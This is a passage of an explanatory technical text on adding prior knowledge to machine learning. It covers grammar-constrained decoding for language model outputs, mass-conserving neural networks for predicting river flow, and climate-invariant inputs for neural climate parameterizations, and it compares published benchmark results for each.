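| `{"paid":true` | `}` | `}` | `}` |

In the fourth row, the mask removes "unknown" and the program rescales the rest, so "true" rises from 30 to 75 per cent.

Constrained decoding adds knowledge when the model is used rather than during training, so it leaves the weights unchanged and needs no labelled examples. As with the output rules for road scenes, the constraint is hard, and a developer can change it without retraining. Training can also include the mask. In *GrammarRL* (2026), the model writes under the grammar during reinforcement learning, and the rewards for its finished outputs adjust its weights.

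### Masking and conditioning

A mask checks only whether a token *can* lead to a valid output, not how likely the model is to produce one. Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, and its chance of completing a valid output is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B. Both tokens can lead to a valid output, so masking leaves A at 0.9. Conditioning, as with the road-scene labels, removes the invalid outputs and rescales the probabilities of the rest. Valid outputs have a total probability of 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 if they start with A and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 if they start with B, so conditioning raises B's probability to 0.09/0.099, or about 0.91.

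Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, write the correct probability of the next token $w_i$ as

$$Q(w_i \mid w_{<i}) \;\propto\; P(w_i \mid w_{<i})\; c(w_{\le i}),$$

where $P$ is the model's own probability and $c$ is the chance that the model, without a mask, would go on to finish validly. Masking amounts to replacing every $c$ above zero with 1. Park and colleagues asked a model for a string of 0s and 1s that ends in 1, which it managed about 90 per cent of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allowed only 00000 and the five-digit strings starting with 1. The model still began with 0 about half of the time, after which only 00000 was possible, and just 30 per cent of its strings ended in 1.

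*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking never makes a correct answer less likely, provided that the prompt and any earlier reasoning stay the same and the grammar allows the answer. Both this result and the previous one hold, because masking raises the probability of every valid output but raises some far more than others. If the correct answer is the only valid one that starts with B, masking raises its probability from 9 to 10 per cent, while conditioning would raise it to 91 per cent.

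Discarding invalid outputs and trying again until one is valid gives exactly the conditional distribution, here after about ten attempts on average. This is a stronger baseline than a single unconstrained attempt, but it can take far too many attempts for strict grammars and long outputs.

### What the correction costs

Computing $c$ exactly would mean considering every possible continuation. The circuits that share this work in the digit tasks don't help here, because each token's probability depends on all the text before it. Park and colleagues therefore estimate $c$ from earlier outputs. Their method, ASAp, starts with ordinary masking, which treats every $c$ as 1. After each output, it adds up the probability the model gave to masked tokens and lowers the estimates accordingly.

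In the example, suppose the first output starts with A, and 99 per cent of the probability after A turns out to be on masked tokens. The estimate for A falls to 0.01, while the estimate for B, which hasn't been tried, stays at 1. On the next attempt, the probability of choosing B is 0.1/0.109, or 0.92. With enough outputs, the estimates converge to the true values.

ASAp can need a great many outputs before its distribution improves. Park and colleagues generated 2,000 per task, and on some tasks the distribution had barely improved by the end. On one programming task, 1,588 of ASAp's outputs were correct, compared with 12 for masking, but on another ASAp did worse, with 69 correct to masking's 363. ASAp is also slower. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured an average of 16.6 seconds per output for ASAp and 3.0 for masking. With a full grammar for SQL, the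 language of database queries, ASAp needed about 84 minutes for a single output.

Özgü and colleagues instead train a small model to predict $c$ from the parser's state and the next token. It learns from 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar, which the parser labels as valid or invalid without human annotation. The simpler of their two main versions took 2.5 seconds per output, less than masking alone, probably because it avoided some long, roundabout outputs. This version came closer than masking to the conditional distribution on 12 of 14 grammars for short formulas and on three of four database queries. These comparisons measure how closely outputs follow the language model's own probabilities, which may favor wrong answers.

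### Validity and speed

*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), the largest test of the tools, collects about 10,000 schemas from real software. The table gives the share of schemas for which each system produced a valid output. The first two columns show a very small model, Llama 3.2 with a billion weights, without a constraint and then with a tool called Guidance. The last column shows OpenAI's constrained mode, which runs on a different model.

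| Schemas | Small model alone | Small model with Guidance | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls | 90% | 96% | 89% |
| GitHub, 10–30 fields | 65% | 86% | 29% |
| GitHub, 30–100 fields | 38% | 69% | 12% |
| GitHub, 100–500 fields | 13% | 41% | 9% |

OpenAI's figures are low because it rejected most schemas that used features it did not support. Between 92 and 100 per cent of the schemas it accepted led to valid outputs. The open tools accepted more schemas and failed more often, sometimes because they ran out of time.

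A mask's guarantee also depends on the program that computes it, which may have bugs. Geng and colleagues ran four open tools on the official JSON Schema test suite, which has 45 feature categories. XGrammar let through invalid data in 38 categories, while Guidance did so in one. The Guidance project hosts the benchmark, which is a reason for some caution about the ranking. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) also reports that existing tools often crash or produce incorrect outputs.

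Constraints can make a model slower or faster. In tests with a larger Llama model, an unconstrained token took about 16 milliseconds. Outlines, another tool, took 30 to 47 milliseconds per token, plus several seconds to compile each schema. Guidance took only 6 to 9 milliseconds per token, because it writes forced tokens without running the model. In the billing example, everything before "true" is forced.

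### Does the format make answers worse?

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) started a long dispute by reporting that strict formats lowered accuracy on reasoning tasks, though they could help with classification. Accuracy barely fell when the model answered in ordinary language and the answer was converted afterwards. Will Kurt, writing for the toolmaker dottxt, replied that the study had used poor prompts and badly designed schemas. Geng and colleagues reran three of the tasks with Kurt's prompts, using Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. When they used Guidance to constrain the output, accuracy rose from 50.7 to 54.0 per cent on joining the last letters of names, from 52.6 to 55.9 on tracking swapped objects, and from 80.1 to 83.8 on school mathematics. The schema had a field for reasoning before the field for the answer.

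The latest measurements still conflict. Nguyen and colleagues tested open models with up to 32 billion weights and found that, with the same prompt and format, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding. But in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing a grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B, which had gained about 3 points in Geng's tests. Asking for JSON without enforcing a grammar changed accuracy by between −5.7 and +3.4 points. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), constraints raised one weak model's score from 0 to 75 per cent, but lowered the first-attempt accuracy of the much larger Hermes-4-405B from 92.5 to 35.0 per cent.

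Nguyen and colleagues prove that a correct mask cannot cause such a fall if the prompts match and the unconstrained answers already fit the grammar, so something else must have differed. The mask may have blocked reasoning that the model would have written before the JSON, or a layout it was used to. The scoring may also have been lenient about the unconstrained model's formatting. Geng and colleagues describe a model that would write "89,000" where the grammar allows only digits. With the comma blocked, it might put a zero in its place and write 890000. A lenient marker would have accepted the original answer, but a strict one would have rejected both. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) treats the results as a property of the whole system, including the prompt, the schema and the checking program.

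One way around the problem is to let the model reason freely and apply the mask only to the final answer. On the last-letters task, Qwen3.5-9B scored 77 per cent when it reasoned inside the JSON, and 90 per cent when it reasoned freely and a second model extracted the answer under a constraint. The older Qwen3-8B, however, did better inside the JSON. According to *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, the grammar doesn't constrain the model's thinking.

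Constraints help more when they include knowledge about the problem as well as the format. Nguyen and colleagues required the answer for four names to have exactly four letters, and restricted answers in a mathematics competition to whole numbers from 0 to 999. Such rules improved results more consistently than the format alone, by up to 17.4 per cent. Forcing a model to begin with "Let's think step by step" usually helped too, but lowered one model's competition score by 6.6 per cent.

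Program code must also follow rules that an ordinary grammar cannot express. For instance, a program must not try to convert a variable to capital letters if it holds a number, but an ordinary grammar doesn't track what each variable holds. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes automata that track this for TypeScript. They more than halved compilation errors across several models and consistently increased the share of programs that worked correctly.

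### What the providers promise

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*, the 2024 launch announcement, reported that its new model followed complex schemas 100 per cent of the time, compared with under 40 per cent for an older GPT-4. The comparison overstates the effect of the mask, since OpenAI had also trained the new model to understand schemas better. The current documentation, in OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* and on Anthropic's page, contains several exceptions:

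| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | output always follows the schema | output follows the schema "in most cases" |
| Stated exceptions | refusals, length limit, content filter | refusals, length limit, capital letters in listed values |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | supported | not supported |
| Schemas that contain themselves | supported | not supported |
| Optional fields | none, but a field may be empty | up to 24 per request |
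| Limits on size | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting | size of the compiled grammar, 180 seconds to compile |

The length limit is an exception because a mask guarantees only that the text so far can still become valid. If the model runs out of tokens before finishing, it can leave brackets open. OpenAI warns of an extreme case in its older JSON mode, which enforces JSON but no particular schema. Without an instruction to write JSON, the model may produce whitespace until it reaches the limit, since JSON permits any amount of it.

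By design, Claude's safety refusals take precedence over the schema, and its capitalisation may differ from the schema's. For example, if the schema lists "Conversation topic 3", Claude may write "Conversation Topic 3" without any error message. Developers can easily handle this by ignoring capitals, but they need to have read the documentation to know about it.

Very large schemas remain a problem. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested the constrained modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on long documents. For financial filings, which needed a schema with 369 fields, no output was valid with or without the constraint. On some schemas that the providers accepted, the constrained output was valid but less accurate than the unconstrained output.

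### Whether strong models still need a mask

*The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models with a schema that was included in the prompt but not enforced. The models had to extract facts from articles, scanned documents and meetings, all supplied as text. A field counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, and every field in an invalid output counted as wrong.

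| Model | Valid outputs | Correct fields | Entirely correct outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.3% | 79.8% | 46.9% |
| Schematron-8B | 98.7% | 73.1% | 37.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.9% | 77.9% | 44.2% |
| GLM-4.7 | 96.5% | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 93.9% | 77.3% | 48.4% |

A mask could repair at most the 0.7 per cent of GPT-5.4's outputs that were invalid. Even if every field in those outputs were then correct, the share of correct fields would rise only from 79.8 to 80.5 per cent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, which probably produce even fewer invalid outputs.

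Masking also distorts the results less when the model already produces mostly valid outputs. Masking never lowers the probability of a valid output, so the probability it gives any particular result can differ from true conditioning by no more than the model's failure rate without masking. If a model would produce valid outputs 99 per cent of the time for some request, the difference is at most 1 percentage point. The distortion in the example with A and B could be so large only because the model would have failed 90 per cent of the time.

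A failure rate of 0.7 per cent still means 7,000 unreadable outputs in a million. A mask is simpler than checking each output and retrying the failures, and it avoids the delay. The gain in validity is much larger for small models and unfamiliar formats.

### Valid form and true content

In the billing example, the model's most probable answer was "unknown", and the schema changed it to "true". The output is valid, but the program that reads it can't detect that the model was unsure. Adding "unknown" to the allowed values would fix this, but whoever writes the schema has to anticipate the need for it. Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in practice when one model listed a person as an "American country music artist" although the source supported only "country music artist". They point out that such errors are harder to notice in a tidy record than in ordinary prose.

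The errors depend much more on the material than on the format. The best model got 83.0 per cent of fields right for articles, 67.2 per cent for scanned documents and 23.7 per cent for the long meeting transcripts. These figures are somewhat low because scoring requires an exact match, so "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American". *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) likewise found that constraints removed small models' errors of form but left errors of meaning, the extent of which depended on the model's size.

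When a model can call other programs, a valid output can also do the wrong thing. A schema can ensure that a request to delete a file includes a properly written file name, but not that the user wanted to delete the file rather than move it.

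## Predicting river flow with water conserved

Water that enters a catchment, the area of land that drains to one point on a river, must either leave it or stay in it. This law holds exactly, but hydrologists' measurements of the water usually don't balance. A network that strictly conserves water therefore has to learn from data in which water is not conserved.

### The task and its score

The usual task is to predict a river's flow on each day from precipitation, temperature, solar radiation and humidity up to that day. The model also receives fixed facts about the catchment, such as its soil and vegetation. Most researchers use CAMELS, a collection of daily records from 671 American catchments with largely natural flow. Researchers express flow as the depth in millimetres the water would have if spread over the whole catchment, so they can compare it directly with rainfall.

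The standard score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

$$\text{NSE} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (Q_t-\hat Q_t)^2}{\sum_t (Q_t-\bar Q)^2},$$

where $Q_t$ is the measured flow on day $t$, $\hat Q_t$ the prediction and $\bar Q$ the average measured flow. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average every day scores 0. Forecasters also care about two harder cases, which are rivers without a gauge and floods larger than any in the record.

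### A memory made of water

Today's flow may come from snow that fell months ago, so the network needs a memory. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) stores its memory in a list of numbers called the cell state, which it updates every day. A forget gate controls how much of each number the network keeps, an input gate how much new information it adds, and an output gate how much of the memory it uses in the prediction. The numbers have no units and aren't constrained to represent amounts of water.

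Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues (2021), in *MC-LSTM*, turned these numbers into stores of water, measured in millimetres. Each day their network computes

$$\mathbf m = \mathbf R\,\mathbf c_{t-1} + \mathbf i\,x, \qquad \mathbf c_t = (1-\mathbf o)\,\mathbf m, \qquad \mathbf h = \mathbf o\,\mathbf m .$$

Here $\mathbf c_{t-1}$ is the water in each store yesterday and $x$ is today's precipitation. The matrix $\mathbf R$ moves water between stores, the input gate $\mathbf i$ divides the precipitation among them, and the output gate $\mathbf o$ sets the share each store releases. The shares in $\mathbf i$ always add up to 1, and so does each column of $\mathbf R$, so neither can create or destroy water. Temperature and the other inputs affect the gates but add no water.

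In an invented example with three stores, A, B and C, 10 mm of rain falls. A passes a tenth of its water to B and a tenth to C, and B passes a tenth of its water to C. The input gate then sends 50 per cent of the rain to A, 30 per cent to B and 20 per cent to C.

| Millimetres of water | Store A | Store B | Trash cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yesterday | 20 | 30 | 5 | 55 |
| After moving water between stores | 16 | 29 | 10 | 55 |
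| After adding the rain | 21 | 32 | 12 | 65 |
| Released (20%, 5% and 50%) | 4.2 | 1.6 | 6.0 | 11.8 |
| Left for tomorrow | 16.8 | 30.4 | 6.0 | 53.2 |

The predicted flow is 4.2 + 1.6 = 5.8 mm. This excludes the 6 mm released by the third store, called the trash cell. The trash cell represents water that never reaches the gauge, mainly because it evaporates or sinks deep into the ground.

This is a hard constraint, and Hoedt and colleagues prove that all the water is accounted for at every step. But no measurement checks what goes into the trash cell, so the network can discard any amount of water there. The law therefore sets only an upper limit on the predicted flow, whose total can't exceed the total precipitation plus the water stored at the start.

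### Scores on the same catchments

The design works very well when the data obey the law exactly. Hoedt and colleagues trained networks to add up two marked numbers in a sequence of 100, then tested them on sequences of 1,000. The mean squared error was 0.009 for the conserving network and 0.727 for an ordinary LSTM. When the numbers could be ten times larger than in training, the errors were 0.8 and 21.4, respectively.

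The advantage mostly disappeared on rivers. In 447 CAMELS catchments, the median NSE was 0.744 with conservation and 0.763 without it. Both networks beat the traditional hydrological models, which other research groups had set up. The best of these, a version of the Swedish model HBV, scored 0.676. The Sacramento model, which treats a catchment as a set of connected buckets, scored 0.603. But the conserving network had a slightly smaller bias than the other network in the top 2 per cent of flows (−14.7 against −15.7 per cent), and Hoedt and colleagues called it the state of the art for flood prediction.

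Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2022) tested that under harder conditions in *Deep learning rainfall–runoff predictions of extreme events*. They worked out how rare each year's largest flood was in each of 498 catchments. They then trained the networks only on years whose largest flood was a five-year flood or smaller (a five-year flood has a 20 per cent chance of being exceeded in any year), and tested them on years with larger floods. The next table compares this with an ordinary split, in which the networks trained on 1981–1995. Its last row shows the National Water Model, which the US government uses for forecasting.

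| Model | NSE, all years 1996–2014 | NSE, years with larger floods than in training | Bias in the top 2% of flows in those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −17% |
| Mass-conserving LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −24% |
| Sacramento model | 0.63 | 0.66 | −31% |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −20% |

The scores are higher in the flood years because flow varies more in wet conditions, which makes a high NSE easier to get. Only the comparison between models is therefore informative. The two networks were level on the ordinary split, but the conserving one scored lower on unfamiliar floods, where its designers would most expect it to help. Its smaller bias on high flows also depended on the test period. Frame and colleagues found the same small advantage as Hoedt's team when they tested on 1989–1999, but for 1996–2014 the bias was −13 per cent with conservation and −7 per cent without.

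The purely data-driven model did not fail on extremes, although many hydrologists had expected it to. The National Water Model predicted peaks slightly better for floods with return periods of 25–50 and 50–100 years, but it had an unfair advantage because the government had calibrated it on data that included the extreme years.

Frame and colleagues were surprised that conserving water made the predictions worse. In an unusually heavy storm, an ordinary LSTM can lose some of the water, while the conserving network has to store or release it. They explain that a constraint can only shrink the set of functions a network can represent, so it helps only if it makes a good function easier to find. That is true, but many functions fit small floods and fail on large ones, and ruling some of those out should have helped. One possible reason it didn't is the trash cell, where the network can put excess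 water instead of releasing it into the river.

### Why a true law can hurt

Suppose that 1,000 mm of rain falls on a catchment in a year, 100 mm evaporates and 900 mm leaves as river flow. If the rain gauges record only 800 mm, a network that conserves water cannot predict the right flow, except briefly by draining the water it has stored. An ordinary LSTM, which does not have to conserve water, can learn that this kind of catchment produces more flow than the recorded rain would allow, in effect correcting its own inputs.

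Besides gauge errors, the measured water budget may not balance because water can enter the catchment through springs fed from outside it, or through pipes and canals, and the data rarely include this water. In 2020 the hydrologist Keith Beven suggested that this might explain why LSTMs beat traditional models, which all have to balance the budget even when the measured inflows and outflows don't match.

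Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested Beven's idea in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*. They used two data sets, Daymet and NLDAS, that give different rainfall figures for the same 530 catchments. Daymet's figures tend to be higher in the eastern United States, and are probably too high there. The table shows the median NSE with each data set.

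| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Both networks did better with Daymet, despite its bias, while the Sacramento model did worse. The networks had evidently learned to allow for the bias and use the extra information in the data. Conservation accounts for at most 0.01 of the 0.12 gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model. Frame and colleagues conclude that strict conservation generally does harm, as Beven argued, but explains only a small part of the gap. They attribute the rest to the traditional models' equations.

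Conservation's share of the gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model depends on the measure. Frame and colleagues also calculated how much information each model's predictions provide about the measured flow. With Daymet data, the figures were 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the conserving network and 0.33 for the Sacramento model, which would make conservation responsible for about two-fifths of the gap.

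The experiment may also have been an easy test for the conserving network. If Daymet's rainfall figures are too high, the trash cell can absorb the surplus. Figures that were too low would be a harder test, because the network has no way to add water. Nearing, Kratzert and colleagues had already written in *A Deep Learning Architecture for Conservative Dynamical Systems* (2020), an early paper on the design, that models sometimes need to enforce conservation only loosely, but their remedy for rivers deals with water losses.

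Frame and colleagues point out that a model of the whole Earth still needs conservation, because small unexplained losses in every catchment could eventually remove all the water from the simulated planet. Wang and Gupta (2023), in *A Mass-Conserving-Perceptron for Machine-Learning-Based Modeling of Geoscientific Systems*, value conservation mainly because people can interpret a store of water more easily than an abstract memory. They built a single unit that conserves water and learns its own rules for release and loss, and used it to model the Leaf River in Mississippi.

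### Letting the network add water

*A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* presents a direct reply to the problem (CONUS is the United States without Alaska and Hawaii). Its network has an extra gate $G$ that can add water as well as remove it, which changes the update of each store to

$$c_t = (1 - o - G)\,m .$$

In the earlier example, store A held 21 mm and released 20 per cent, leaving 16.8 mm. With $G=-0.1$ it would keep 18.9 mm, so 2.1 mm of water would be created. With $G=0.1$ it would keep 14.7 mm, so 2.1 mm would disappear without being released. The network must keep $G$ between $-o$ and $1-o$, so a store can never become negative, and the water created in it can never exceed the water it releases that day. The network no longer strictly conserves water, but $G$ can be used to calculate how much water it added or removed, and when.

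*Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compares the strict and relaxed forms on the headwaters of the North Platte, a snowy watershed of 3,688 km² in Colorado. It also introduces PECAN, a model that divides the watershed into 4-kilometre squares. Each square has a fast and a slow water store, and a fixed routing program carries the released water downstream. The table gives the NSE at the watershed's outlet for 2013–2022.

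| Training | LSTM | Strict conservation | Relaxed conservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| This watershed only, weather averaged | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 532 watersheds together, weather averaged | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| This watershed only, on a grid (PECAN) | – | 0.76 | 0.81 |

VIC, a traditional model on the same grid, scored 0.78. Relaxing conservation helped in two of the three settings and hurt in the one with the least information, perhaps because a single watershed's averaged weather may hold too little information to train the extra gate. Strict conservation lowered the score when the network trained on one watershed and raised it when it trained on 532, so it did not make up for a shortage of data.

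The middle row also goes against the results from hundreds of catchments, because here both conserving networks beat the ordinary one. The LSTM trained on all the watersheds had the best correlation with the measured flow (0.95) but predicted 30 per cent too much water overall. Strict conservation reduced the excess to 17 per cent and the relaxed form to 10 per cent. This is only one watershed, but one would expect a limit on the total volume to help with that kind of error.

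PECAN learned only from river flow, so Wang and colleagues could check its stores against separate estimates of snow and soil moisture. The stores resembled soil moisture over time, but the model removed winter snow water from the system too early instead of keeping it for the spring melt. Conserving water evidently doesn't ensure that a model puts it in the right place at the right time. Hoedt's team had done better with snow, at least in the catchment they showed, where four memory cells together closely followed the snowpack that a standard snow model calculated.

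### Learning the settings of a hydrological model

A differentiable hydrological model contains much more knowledge than a conserving LSTM. It keeps the equations of a traditional model, such as HBV, and uses a neural network only to set the parameters. In the simplest case, a bucket that holds $S$ millimetres of water releases $kS$ each day, where $k$ depends on the soil and the slope. If the bucket holds 50 mm and the network outputs $k=0.1$, the predicted flow is 5 mm. If the gauge measured 7 mm, the squared error is $(50k-7)^2 = 4$, and its derivative with respect to $k$ is $2\times(5-7)\times 50=-200$, so raising $k$ slightly would reduce the error. Automatic differentiation propagates this derivative back through the equations to the network's weights. One network learns from thousands of catchments at once, whereas engineers traditionally calibrate a model for each catchment separately.

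Because the network sets parameters from the catchment's features, it can also set them for a river without a gauge. *Distinct hydrologic response patterns and trends worldwide revealed by physics-embedded learning* (Ji, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, developed with 4,746 basins and tested on 61 large rivers left out of training. For the 28 rivers with less human influence, the average error in yearly runoff was 32 mm, compared with 62 and 75 mm for two established global models. For the other 33, it was 42 mm, compared with 52 and 93 mm. The established models also conserve water, so conservation doesn't explain the improvement, which most likely came from learning the parameters. Some of the smaller training basins may lie upstream of the test rivers, which would make the test a little easier than predicting a river in an entirely ungauged region.

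A network without any hydrological equations can also predict flow in ungauged catchments, provided that it has trained on enough other catchments. Researchers test this by leaving some catchments out of training and treating them as ungauged. According to *A Comprehensive Review of Deep Learning Applications in Hydrology and Water Resources* (2020), an LSTM tested this way beat both the National Water Model and the Sacramento model, even though the Sacramento model had been calibrated.

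The strongest evidence for built-in physics comes from an hourly model. Many dangerous floods rise and fall within a day, so daily averages hide their peaks. *Hourly U.S.-wide flood simulation* (Yang, Lonzarich and colleagues, September 2026) presents a differentiable version of HBV that covers more than 800,000 stretches of river. At 2,831 gauges, its median hourly NSE was 0.683, against 0.461 for the current National Water Model. It also captured 33 per cent more of the floods with a return period of 50 years or more, where capturing a flood means predicting its peak to within 20 per cent and three hours.

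Yang and colleagues report an even larger advantage, 159 per cent more floods, over an LSTM system built for operational use. That system is a weak baseline, though. On the CAMELS catchments it scored only 0.457, while other LSTMs did much better:

| Model | Median hourly NSE | Typical bias in high flows, ignoring sign |
|---|---|---|
| Differentiable HBV | 0.710 | 13.4% |
| MTS-LSTM | 0.726 | 16.8% |
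| MF-LSTM | 0.716 | 15.4% |
| National Water Model | 0.545 | 17.1% |

The better LSTMs match or slightly exceed the differentiable model in overall skill, but the differentiable model predicts the rarest floods more accurately. For floods with a return period above 100 years, its errors were about 39 per cent in peak height and about 3 hours in peak timing, compared with 59 per cent and 5.5 hours for MTS-LSTM.

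This seems to contradict Frame and colleagues' finding that, with daily data, adding physics made floods harder to predict. But the only physics in their network was the conservation of water, while HBV's equations also describe how water moves. When Yang and colleagues added one such equation, for rain that falls faster than the soil can absorb it, the errors in flood peaks fell in every class of rarity, while the average scores hardly changed. An ordinary LSTM also can't predict flows above a maximum set by the weights of its final layer, because each number it passes to that layer lies between −1 and 1.

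The comparison with the LSTMs is not quite fair, because the differentiable model used a different rainfall data set. In Frame's 2023 study, changing the rainfall data alone raised an LSTM's score from 0.74 to 0.77, and the effect on extreme hourly peaks could be larger. A convincing test would train both kinds of model on the same rainfall data and exclude the largest floods from training. The differentiable model also performs poorly in dry regions, where its median NSE fell to 0.343.

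### Testing the physics directly

A high score for flow is weak evidence that a model conserves water. In *HydroTuring*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted two simple models to the same record, one that conserves water and one with a hidden loss of 15 per cent. The models scored 0.97 and 0.93 respectively, both of which hydrologists would call very good.

HydroTuring is a set of 37 tests, of which 24 cover conservation of mass, 7 energy and 6 momentum. Each test generates new artificial weather and checks the model's response. One requires the water budget over ten years to balance to within 5 per cent of the precipitation. Others run the same case twice with a single change. For instance, adding a storm must not change the model's output for the period before it, and supplying the same weather by the minute, the hour or the day must give nearly the same volume of runoff.

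Li and colleagues ran the tests on 32 models. Of the 28 that they could score on at least five tests, only three passed everything, and those were reference models built to be exact. Traditional models passed 76 per cent of their scored tests and AI models 74 per cent, so being based on physics gave almost no advantage. An LSTM already trained for flood forecasting failed 6 of 11. A conserving network would pass the long-term budget tests by design, but most failures concerned the response to a change, or stores that went outside their physical range. Almost half of the combinations of model and test went unscored, because many models don't output the quantities that a test needs.

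Li and colleagues also write that deep learning models tend to lose more accuracy than well-calibrated traditional models outside their training record, citing Frame's 2022 study. But in that study, the errors of the Sacramento model, a traditional one, grew faster than the LSTM's as floods became rarer.

One of the paired tests checks how a model responds to a warmer climate. If the rain stays the same and the air gets warmer, more water should evaporate and less should run off. A model passes if its predicted flow changes in the right direction. The result is not a skill score, because nobody can measure a river's flow in a climate that hasn't happened yet. *Evaluating The Functional Realism Of Deep Learning Rainfall-Runoff Models* reports that in snowy regions, LSTMs treat the air's capacity to evaporate water as a cause of snowmelt flow, presumably because both rise on warm, sunny days.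 In a future with less snow, such a network might still predict meltwater when there is no snow to melt.

A conserving network could not do this for long, because it would run out of water. That would be an advantage, but Frame and colleagues expected a similar advantage for large floods and did not find it. Atmospheric scientists can test their models more directly, by simulating a warmer climate and checking the models' predictions against the simulation.

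## Climate model components tested in warmer climates

A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells, often about 100 kilometres wide, and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. A storm cloud may be only a few kilometres wide, so the model can't represent it directly. But clouds heat and dry the air and block sunlight, so the model needs a formula, called a parameterization, that estimates their combined effect from the average conditions in the cell. Parameterizations are among the largest sources of uncertainty in projections of future warming.

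A neural network can learn a climate model component from a simulation detailed enough to contain individual storms. The network receives the temperature and humidity at each height in a column of air, and predicts how quickly small-scale processes heat and moisten each level. But a network trained on today's climate has to extrapolate to a warmer one. *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning* (Beucler, Gentine and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier network that worked in climates 1 to 2 K (1 to 2 °C) warmer than its training climate but made large errors at 4 K of warming. The errors remained when researchers forced such a network to obey conservation laws almost exactly.

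### Inputs that change less with warming

Beucler's team rewrote the inputs so that their distributions in a warm climate resemble those in a cold one. The most important input is humidity. Networks usually receive specific humidity, the mass of water vapour per kilogram of air. The most vapour that air can normally hold rises almost exponentially with temperature, so warming produces values that never occurred in training. Relative humidity divides the vapour present by that limit:

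$$\text{RH} \approx 1.61\,\frac{p\,q}{e_{\text{sat}}(T)},$$

where $p$ is the air pressure, $q$ the specific humidity and $e_{\text{sat}}$ the vapour pressure of saturated air at temperature $T$. It stays mostly between 0 and 1 in any climate, and its distribution changes little.

Another input is the latent heat flux, the heat that evaporation carries from the surface into the air. It depends on the wind and on how much more vapour the air could hold. Dividing by the second quantity leaves mostly the effect of the wind, which changes less with warming. In this invented example, the pressure is 1,000 hectopascals and the wind is the same in both climates:

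| | Cold climate | Warm climate |
|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 22°C | 30°C |
| Most vapour the air can hold | 16.5 g/kg | 26.4 g/kg |
| Specific humidity | 13.2 g/kg | 21.1 g/kg |
| **Relative humidity** | 80% | 80% |
| Latent heat flux | 100 W/m² | 160 W/m² |
| **Rescaled flux** | 0.012 kg/m²/s | 0.012 kg/m²/s |

If the training data includes no air warmer than 22°C, a specific humidity of 21.1 g/kg is far outside its range. The rescaled inputs, however, are the same in the training climate and the warmer one.

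Temperature needs a different treatment. Subtracting the surface temperature from the temperature at every height works near the ground but fails about 10 to 15 kilometres up, where the air hardly warms when the surface does. Beucler and colleagues instead use the buoyancy of an imaginary plume of air that rises from the surface:

$$B = g\,\frac{T_{\text{plume}}-T}{T},$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. If the plume is 1 K warmer than surrounding air at 250 K, it accelerates upwards at about 0.04 m/s². Storms grow because rising air is warmer than its surroundings, so this difference is more informative than either temperature alone.

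The main test used an "aquaplanet", a simulated planet covered entirely by ocean. The networks were trained on a climate 4 K colder than the present one and tested on a climate 4 K warmer than the present one. In the tropics, where the surface was warmer than anywhere in the training data, the error of the network with ordinary inputs rose about tenfold. Converting only the humidity input to relative humidity cut that error by a factor of 5 to 10. Transforming all three inputs brought the error within about 25 per cent of that of a network trained on the warm climate.

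The next table gives mean squared errors over the whole planet, in W²/m⁴, for models trained on the cold aquaplanet. For comparison, a network trained and tested on the warm aquaplanet had an error of 362.

| Model | Cold aquaplanet | Warm aquaplanet | Cold planet with continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, ordinary inputs | 288 | 759 | 242 |
| Network, ordinary inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 1,098 |
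| Network, transformed inputs | 169 | 422 | 297 |
| The same with dropout and batch normalization | 198 | 483 | 224 |

The transformation made almost no difference in the training climate, so an ordinary test would not have shown its value. As with rotational symmetry, the knowledge protects mainly against the shift it describes, and the transformation was less useful when the geography changed. On the planet with continents, simple linear regression beat the network with transformed inputs until the team added two standard techniques against overfitting. In the opposite direction, from a cold planet with continents to the cold aquaplanet, transforming the inputs raised the network's error from 247 to 312.

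Beucler and colleagues also trained networks on both the cold and the warm climate. The transformed inputs still gave lower errors in about 95 per cent of comparisons, and their advantage was clearest when data were plentiful. This supports the claim that knowledge makes learning more efficient, but not the usual expectation that it helps most when data are scarce.

### Running the network inside a climate model

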